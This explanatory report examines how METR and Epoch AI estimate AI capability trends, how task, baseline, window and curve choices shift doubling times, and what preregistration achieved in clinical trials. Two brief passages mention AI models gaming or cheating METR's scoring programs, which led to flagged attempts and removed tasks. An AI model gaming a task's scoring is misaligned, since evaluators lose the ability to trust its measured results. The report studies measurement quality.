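# Preregistered analysis plans and held-out tasks for measuring AI capability trends

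## How AI capability trends are estimated, and what it means to commit in advance

An AI capability trend is an estimate of how fast AI systems are improving at some kind of work. Researchers produce one by giving tasks to models released at different dates, turning each model's results into a single number, and fitting a line through those numbers over time. Two widely used series come from METR and Epoch AI. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI combines scores from many existing tests into one index.

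These estimates matter outside research. Many leading AI developers have committed to using capability measurements to decide what safeguards their models need. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart with helping to start the push for slower AI development. Advocates of slower development include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

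Researchers who estimate an AI capability trend have to choose the tasks, models and statistics, and they usually make some of those choices after seeing results. One remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a time-stamped plan of what a group will measure and how, before anyone can know the results. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have used it for years. Following one estimate from the raw data to the published number helps show what preregistration could fix in AI measurement.

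### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR begins with a task suite, the full set of tasks on which it scores models. The original suite had 170 tasks: 66 that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 that take 1 minute to 30 hours, and 7 machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. In one of the shortest tasks, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and in an eight-hour task, it must write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. A program scores every task.

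METR then needs a human baseline, which is the time a skilled person takes to complete each task. It timed contracted professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average, and used its own staff for the shortest tasks. The paper uses more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary mean is. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

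Next the models attempt the same tasks. Each model works through a scaffold, software that passes it the instructions, runs its commands and returns the output. Results vary between attempts, so Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task. METR now makes six runs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

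For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, the logarithms are natural, and h and β are fitted to each model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Closely related tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, form a family, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n so that large families do not dominate the fit.

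The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which requires β × (log h − log t) = log 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, for example, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so β is close to 1. With β = 1, the predicted chance of success simplifies to h / (h + t), which is about 80% (59/74) for a 15-minute task, 20% for a four-hour task and 11% for an eight-hour task.

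The last step turns the horizons into a trend. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log h = a + b × (release date), so that doubling time = (log 2) / b

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That corresponds to b of about 0.0033 per day, or growth of about 3.4 times a year. As a rough check using only the end points, OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That 3,300-fold increase is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 6.3 months. The fitted line gives a slightly slower pace because it uses all the leading models, and o3 lies above it.

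The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks and has little to do with how long a model can work alone, because AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times used for comparison are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

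Nguyen and Fithian define the estimand, the quantity the method sets out to estimate, more formally. For a given population of tasks, let p(t) be a model's average chance of success on the tasks that take a person time t. The 50% horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5. A horizon is therefore defined only for a particular population of tasks, which METR chooses and may need to change. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it introduced in January 2026. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

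### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other main type of measure does not use the time humans take on tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combined 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) as of mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope for that benchmark. The curve resembles METR's, but Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, linking benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". The index can, however,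 cover periods longer than any single benchmark remains useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used the same framework to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations.

### Where the measuring group chooses

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "involved many somewhat arbitrary choices", and METR publishes enough detail for a reader to find most of them.

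The largest is the choice of tasks. When METR updated its suite to version 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR (2026) gave good reasons for the removals and revisions, such as confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that models could easily cheat on. It also acknowledged having updated the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria", and thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the update also slightly changed the quantity being estimated.

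Human baselines depend on who is timed and on how missing times are filled in. On a handful of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so the same work could count as a short task or a long one. Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. Across the whole suite, 29% of tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

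METR also decides which models to measure. It tells readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, since its capacity is limited and it sometimes picks a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Staff choose each model's prompting and tools by testing the model on a small development set before the main run. The effort can differ a good deal between models. In the original paper, OpenAI's o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received two to three engineer-weeks of this work, while the others used the same scaffold with minor changes at most.

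Scoring leaves room for judgment after the runs are complete. METR flags attempts in which a model may have gamed the scoring program, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the result.

The last choices are statistical. METR's original method gives each model its own slope β; a later METR analysis tried one slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line dependence on log time with a flexible curve, because they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Analysts must also choose when the trend line begins, which could reasonably be 2019, 2023 or 2024. Finally, they must choose a headline result, for example the 50% or 80% horizon, and whether to report a doubling time or a forecast date.

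### Why honest choices can bias a result

Researcher degrees of freedom are the reasonable choices in design, data and analysis that can change a result. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn introduced the term in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated experiments with no real effect and let the analyst choose freely in four common decisions, such as which of two outcomes to report and whether to add participants after a first look at the results. This freedom raised the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to about 61%.

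In that simulation, an analyst tries several analyses and reports the one that worked. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that the same problem can arise when an analyst runs only one analysis. If the analyst chose it after looking at the data, even for sensible reasons, different data would have led to a different sensible choice. Standard error calculations assume that the procedure would have been the same whatever the data, so they understate how much the result could have varied.

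In estimating AI trends, bias toward an expected answer is a greater danger than a false discovery. Suppose a group expects a doubling time of seven months, and its first fit gives four. The staff check the tasks, find two with faulty scoring, and fix them, which raises the estimate to five and a half months. If the first fit had given seven months, they would probably have checked less carefully, and any faulty tasks that pushed the estimate toward seven would have stayed in. Each decision is defensible, but the published estimate is still biased toward what the group expected.

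METR's account of its own work describes ordinary research in which early results shaped the design. An early analysis of nine models from 2023 and 2024 had very wide error bars, and gave a different trend when restricted to 2024. The team responded by writing the 66 short tasks, which allowed it to measure models back to GPT-2. This was sensible and done with care, since the task authors worked without seeing how models performed, but the team made this design decision after looking at the trend. Kwa and colleagues also report that they chose their method partly in light of robustness checks, in which they reran the analysis with altered methods. They found the results largely robust, which is real evidence in their favor, though weaker than if they had settled the method first.

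The published confidence interval does not capture most of this. METR computes it by resampling task families, tasks and runs, so it shows how the answer might change with a different sample of similar tasks. The interval does not account for the choice of window, models or people to time. Just two defensible options at each of the eight points above (tasks, baselines, models, prompting and tools, scoring, curve, window, headline) would produce 256 possible analyses, and the interval applies to only one of them.

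### Three commitments

A measuring group could bind itself in three ways.

A registered plan is a preregistration that specifies every step of the analysis, from raw data to reported number. The research group deposits it somewhere that records the date and prevents unrecorded edits. Its main use is to separate confirmatory analysis, which the group chose before seeing the data, from exploratory analysis, which it chose afterwards. Exploratory analysis is still legitimate, but readers can tell which kind they are reading.

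Frozen code is the analysis program itself, deposited in a fixed version before the new data exist. Even a careful written plan leaves gaps. For example, "logistic regression, weighted by task family" does not specify the regularization, which is how strongly the fit pulls extreme values toward the middle. In March 2026, METR corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its measurements. Frozen code would publicly lock in the regularization setting, along with any errors in it.

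A held-out task is one that the group keeps from the public, AI developers or the people who choose the analysis. A held-out task is sealed if it also stays closed until a planned time and the group can prove that nobody has altered it since a stated date.

METR already does things that resemble preregistering analyses and holding out tasks. It publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can rerun the analysis and try other choices, but publication after the fact does not show which choices METR made before seeing the results. It also keeps most of its tasks private so that developers do not train on them, but its own staff can see and revise them.

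| Choice | Registered plan | Frozen code | Sealed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Rules for adding, repairing and dropping tasks | No hold | Proof that the tasks are unchanged |
| Human baselines | Whom to time, how often, and when an estimate may stand in | Calculation of task length from raw times | Task lengths, if sealed with the tasks |
| Models | Eligible-model rule | Automatic use of that rule | No hold |
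| Prompting and tools | Scaffold, budget and permitted tuning | Fixed version of the scaffold, if included | No tuning on the test tasks |
| Scoring | Pass marks and procedure for suspected cheating | Calculation of pass or fail from raw scores | Scoring programs, if sealed with the tasks |
| Curve | Type of curve and weights | Every remaining setting | No hold |
| Time window | Start and end dates | Same dates, built in | No hold |
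| Headline | Which number leads | Calculation of that number | No hold |

The registered plan covers every row, but for some rows it can fix only a procedure. Nobody can list next year's models by name, so the plan needs an eligible-model rule, set in advance, for which future models enter the analysis. Epoch AI already has a partial version of such a rule. To enter its index, a model needs normalized scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on at least four benchmarks. Suspected cheating is harder to plan for because reviewers still have to judge each case. The plan could specify who reviews these cases and whether they may know which model they are judging.

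All three commitments are fully effective only for models that METR has not yet tested. METR has already seen how dozens of past models perform on its tasks, so if it registered a start date of 2019 or 2023 today, it would be choosing that date after seeing the historical trend.

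## How much the measuring group's choices change the trend

METR has changed its task suite twice since its original paper, and several outside analysts have refitted its published data. Their results show how much the trend depends on many of the choices that a registered plan would fix. Some choices mainly change the trend's level, meaning the horizon of a particular model, while others change its slope and therefore the doubling time.

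### Level and slope

If the leading horizon today is h and horizons double every D days, the wait until they reach a target H is

wait = D × log₂(H / h)

If METR's method made every horizon twice as long as it should be, the trend line would sit one doubling too high but have the same slope. Every forecast date would then be too early by one doubling time, whether the target was a week-long task or a year-long one. An error in the doubling time itself matters more. If the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the wait is twice as long, so the error in the date grows with the distance to the target.

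A measurement choice changes the trend's slope only if it affects old and new models differently. If a choice halves GPT-4's measured time horizon but leaves GPT-5's unchanged, progress looks faster even though GPT-5 performed no better.

### Tasks and models

METR's move to version 1.1 of its suite in January 2026 is the best available measurement of what task choice can do, because METR ran some of the same models on both versions. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. Of the original tasks, 102 stayed exactly as they were and 53 stayed in revised form. For models released since 2023, METR found that the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means growth about a quarter faster. The horizons of single models moved by more than that:

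| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' scores fell and the newer models' scores rose, which steepens the trend line. A rough calculation shows that these changes are enough to explain the new doubling time. On average, scores fell by about 48% for the two GPT-4 versions and rose by about 31% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This increases the ratio between the two ends of the series by a factor of 2.5, which adds 1.3 doublings over the 27 months between them and would shorten the doubling time from 165 days to about 130. Roughly 70% of the shift comes from the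 lower GPT-4 scores.

METR points out that the new doubling time lies within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. It also explains that this is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for a complete change of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so the estimate should have moved less.

The update clearly helped at the top of the range, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and lowering the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, the number of these long tasks with measured human times fell from 6 to 5, and the narrower interval does not account for errors in the estimated times.

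METR also chose which models to run again. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 it had measured before, and the number of leading models used to estimate the trend fell from 17 to 11. Some models were no longer available, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the scaffold. METR left out others because they were far from the frontier when released and so were unlikely to affect the trend. These reasons are sensible, but the comparison between 165 and 131 days now reflects a change of models as well as a change of tasks. The tasks were probably the main cause of the difference, since the shifts in four models are enough to account for it.

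At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, its in-house testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, which suggests they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On the new tasks, METR ran three models with both programs and got nearly the same horizons from each, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. The software change therefore explains little of the change in slope.

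When a series is short, a lot can depend on the choice of models, as a different METR chart shows. In November 2026 METR published a study suggesting that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the study's chart of Anthropic models' capability scores using several subsets of the models, such as only the public ones or only the Opus line. A single jump at the Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the points quite well. This is a forum user's informal redrawing, and METR could publish very little of the underlying data, so the example supports asking for an eligible-model rule but gives little reason to prefer 1.63 to 2.

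### The time window

METR's January release gives three doubling times for the same task suite, depending on when the trend line starts. The last column below shows how long it would take horizons to grow from 320 minutes, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is a 31-fold increase, or almost exactly five doublings.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 | Time to a one-month horizon |
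|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

Projected from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the trends for the three windows reach a one-month horizon in July 2028, September 2027 and February 2027. The uncertainty METR reports is too small to explain the difference. Its interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days for version 1.1 since 2023, and 162 to 223 days for the original suite since 2019.

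When METR changed the tasks, its estimate of the rate of progress since 2019 stayed the same, but its estimate for the period since 2023 became a quarter faster. The 2019 trend did not change partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which keep the early end of the fitted line in place. The changes to the later estimates made the series slightly more curved without making that line steeper.

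Online posts and press reports have tended to give a doubling time without saying what period it covers. An online post, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), presented the January release as showing that growth had risen from about 3.3-fold to tenfold a year. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. The original paper gave a headline figure of about seven months and mentioned that the recent pace might be faster.

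Trends fitted over very short windows are especially unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. A few months later, with more models, METR's fit to the original suite for 2024 and 2025 together gave 109 days, shorter than either of Greenblatt's single-year figures. Each window contains so few leading models that the result depends heavily on which ones fall at its ends.

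The faster recent figures may still be right. If AI capabilities had grown at a constant exponential rate since 2019, the three windows would give the same trend apart from noise, so the gap between them suggests that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three metrics that mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, which tests models without external tools, but the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. If there was a real break, a line that starts in 2019 averages two different rates and is a poor guide to the next few years.

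Forecasters had to deal with this ambiguity. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), but Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November the longest horizons reached about a human work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours within a year requires a doubling time of about four months or less. At the long-run pace, it would have taken about 19 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks again in between, but on this evidence the 2019 window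 was the worst guide of the three.

### The shape of the trend

An analyst can allow for a change of pace simply by choosing a window of time, or by fitting a curve that bends. Jonas Moss (2026) fitted such curves in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a Bayesian item response model that lets the ability of AI models follow a chosen path over time. Moss tried a straight line (exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic curve (growth that keeps accelerating), a power law (which can accelerate or slow down) and an S-shaped curve that levels off.

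All four curves fitted the version 1.1 data about equally well, and Moss could not choose between them by how well they predicted the results, but their forecasts were very different. On average, the 50% horizon reaches 125 years of human work in July 2032 with the straight line, December 2029 with the quadratic curve, and June 2030 with the power law. With the S-shaped curve, it almost never reaches that level.

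The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That interval holds only if growth is exponential. The other shapes have no single doubling time, because their pace changes from year to year.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that data going back to GPT-2 would probably leave the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law as the best fits. Moss then added the older models and found that the fits were still hard to tell apart, and that the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The choice of curve therefore remains a matter of judgment, and for forecasts more than a few doublings ahead, it matters more than anything in METR's confidence interval.

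### The success curve

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, examined how much a model's horizon depends on METR's choice of a logistic success curve. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was then the longest METR had measured. Because few of METR's tasks are longer than that, the data constrain the curve less for this model than for any other.

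The logistic curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds, but models occasionally do. The fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a handful of these failures flatten the whole curve. This moves the 50% mark to longer tasks and the 80% mark to shorter ones. Barry demonstrated the effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved Claude Opus 4.6's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

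The 50% and 80% time horizons both come from the same logistic curve. Kwa (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that this curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. As a result, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's method of estimating time horizons. Some gave all models the same slope, some capped the chance of success at 99.5% even on trivial tasks, and some replaced the logistic curve with other shapes or simple moving averages. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most of these methods gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's and a longer 80% horizon. The differences were smaller for most other models.

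Barry compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from a curve fitted to the other families. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

Nguyen and Fithian improved on that single-slope version. In their spline model, all the AI models share one flexible curve for difficulty. Their item response model also gives each task its own difficulty, allows related tasks to be similarly hard, and accounts for repeated runs tending to agree. If the runs were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happens 83% of the time, so eight runs provide much less information than eight independent observations would.

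Both statistical models predicted results on unseen task families better than the single-slope logistic curve did on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. The estimates changed most for six AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. All the methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest AI models.

Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a slightly better model can have a much longer horizon in that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This probably also explains why the two GPT-4 estimates moved so much when METR changed its tasks. Both are in the range where solving a few more or fewer tasks changes the horizon a lot. The trend since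 2023 therefore starts from the models with the least stable horizons, and those models account for most of the January change in its slope.

### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats the human time for each task as exact, but Barry found that these times are very noisy. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4.

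Errors of this kind do not cancel out, because the tasks at the top of a noisy list are there partly because their recorded times happen to be too high. Barry therefore thinks that most of the longest tasks are shorter than METR records, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the newest models. Barry estimated the size of the effect with a technique called SIMEX, which adds noise to the data, measures how the answer changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the adjustment reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

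Adjusting for noise in the human times also brought the estimates from different success curves closer together. After the adjustment, four versions of the fit put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Some of the difference between the curves' original estimates may come from errors in the human times.

Correcting for noise also changes the slope, because it lowers the latest 50% horizons but barely changes those from before Claude Opus 4.5. The full adjustment lengthens the doubling time from about 4.6 months to 5.0 when calculated from only the end points, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This change of about 9% is much smaller than the effect of the window.

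The 80% horizon is less robust. Moss argued that METR's 80% figures were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR had published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes when averaging over all tasks of a given length. Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the curve already reflects the mixture of easy and hard tasks. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not a "typical" one, but doubted that it was a proper average either.

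Barry's separate Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent models that were about twice METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Reasonable methods can produce very different results. For the latest model in Moss's data, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's average-based horizon was about 5 minutes, while Barry's approach suggested a longer horizon than METR's. Moss regarded the gap between METR's definition and the average-based one as mostly a shift in level, and it moved forecast dates by 10 to 20 months.

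Barry judged that the selection of tasks matters more than any of these statistical choices, often by a factor of two in both directions. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, already includes that uncertainty, and most of Barry's alternative estimates fall inside it. Leaving out the public tasks lowered this model's horizon by 40%, and correcting the regularization mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Both changes are small compared with the interval, but the choice of method can still move the central estimate, which most people quote.

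### Evidence that the doubling time is stable

The strongest evidence in METR's favor is that the doubling time changes little even when changes to the analysis shift the time horizons a lot. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the human times, including the effect of failed human attempts and of tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

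These results fit the distinction between level and slope. If METR had timed slower people on every task, all the horizons would be longer by a similar factor and the slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias that would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, its recorded times for the long tasks would be too short. That would understate the newest models' horizons the most and make progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for more. The analysis also varied only the human times, so it does not show whether the doubling time is robust to the choice of window or tasks.

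Changing the success curve gives a similar result. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (2025) observed that many different curves still produce the exponential trend. Moss's 4.3 months is close to the roughly 4 months from METR's own method, even though the two statistical models are quite different. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled each AI model's underlying ability to minutes, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The METR trend seems to track general ability on this suite very well, even where its conversion into human time is doubtful.

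METR's November 2026 update is a further test because it changed the tasks again. The new suite added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and Kinniment and colleagues ran their own robustness checks. According to Faisal, the exponential trend continued, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. This is good evidence that fast growth was not limited to the earlier suite. Showing whether growth sped up during 2026 would require comparing the same window on the same tasks.

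The stability also applies mainly to work that a program can check. METR's update included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A suite with many more such tasks could produce a lower trend line with a different slope.

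For the doubling time, a registered plan would help most by fixing the time window, the shape of the trend and the rules for changing tasks. For a single model's horizon, it would also need to specify how to handle human completion times and which success curve to use.

| Choice | Effect on level (one model's horizon) | Effect on slope (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | None | 196, 131 or 89 days with the same suite |
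| Shape of the trend | Little for models already measured | No single doubling time unless growth is exponential; a 125-year horizon arrives in 2029, 2030 or 2032, or never |
| Tasks | −57% to +55% between the two suites | 165 to 131 days since 2023; no change since 2019 |
| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6; little change before Opus 4.5 | About 9% longer, from end points |
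| Human times | Up to a factor of 2.3 either way | Less than 10% |
| Success curve | 1.5-fold spread at 50% and 2-fold at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Small |
| Definition of the 80% horizon | From about 8 times shorter to 2 times longer than METR's figure | Small |
| Testing software | −35% to +34% on the original tasks; much less on the new ones | No clear direction |
| Models included | None | Not separated from the change of tasks, but probably small in January 2026 |

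## What preregistration achieved in medicine, psychology and economics

A registered plan could set in advance most of the choices that affect METR's trend. The best evidence on whether such plans change what researchers report comes from medicine, psychology and economics, where researchers have registered thousands of studies. The measured effects range from very large to undetectable.

### How a clinical trial commits in advance

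A clinical trial usually has two documents that fix its methods. The registration is short and public. The statistical analysis plan is much longer, and the trial's statisticians often finish it while the trial is running.

The sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible for the trial) files the registration, ideally before the first patient enrolls. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022) describes ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine launched in 2000, as the largest registry in the world. A registration gives the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the result investigators will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths from any cause within five years.

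In the years after 2001, many major medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance as a condition of publication. Compliance grew slowly. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review that pooled 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the share of trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

A registration is too brief to specify the full analysis. The statistical analysis plan specifies which patients to include, how to handle those who drop out, which statistical model to use and when the trial may be stopped after an early look at the data. In a blinded trial, patients and staff do not know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. The statisticians can check the combined data for missing values and faulty records and amend the plan in response. They then sign and date it before anyone reveals the treatment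 groups. ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics in drug trials, asks sponsors to record when the plan was finalized and when the groups were revealed.

Suppose 40 patients drop out of a trial. If the statisticians count dropouts as treatment failures, the drug will look better when most of the 40 were taking the placebo, and worse when most were taking the drug. Statisticians who know who took the drug can work out which rule helps it. Blinding them prevents them from choosing a rule to favor either side, even though the data already exist.

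### Large heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared heart trials from before and after registration became standard. They looked for every large trial (direct costs above $500,000 a year) of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. They found 55 published trials and recalculated each one's result on its primary outcome in the same way. They counted a result as null if it showed no statistically significant effect in either direction.

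| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Null result | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The later trials also give some evidence about the cause. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present one of those measures as the main result, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the two successful trials are among the twelve. That is close to the rate before 2000, so freedom to choose the outcome would have been enough to produce the older success rate, although this does not prove that the earlier investigators chose outcomes this way.

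The study's main weakness is that registration coincides exactly with the date of publication, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several possibilities. Later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since about the same share used a placebo (60% before and 64% after). Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. They say that their design cannot establish causation.

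By a rough count from their list of trials, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged success by a bodily measurement such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with only 4 of the 25 later trials. A drug can usually change such a measurement more easily than it can prevent deaths. This shift does not account for the drop, because the drop also appears among trials whose primary outcome was death, heart attack or a similar event. Of those trials, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and only 1 of 21 did afterwards.

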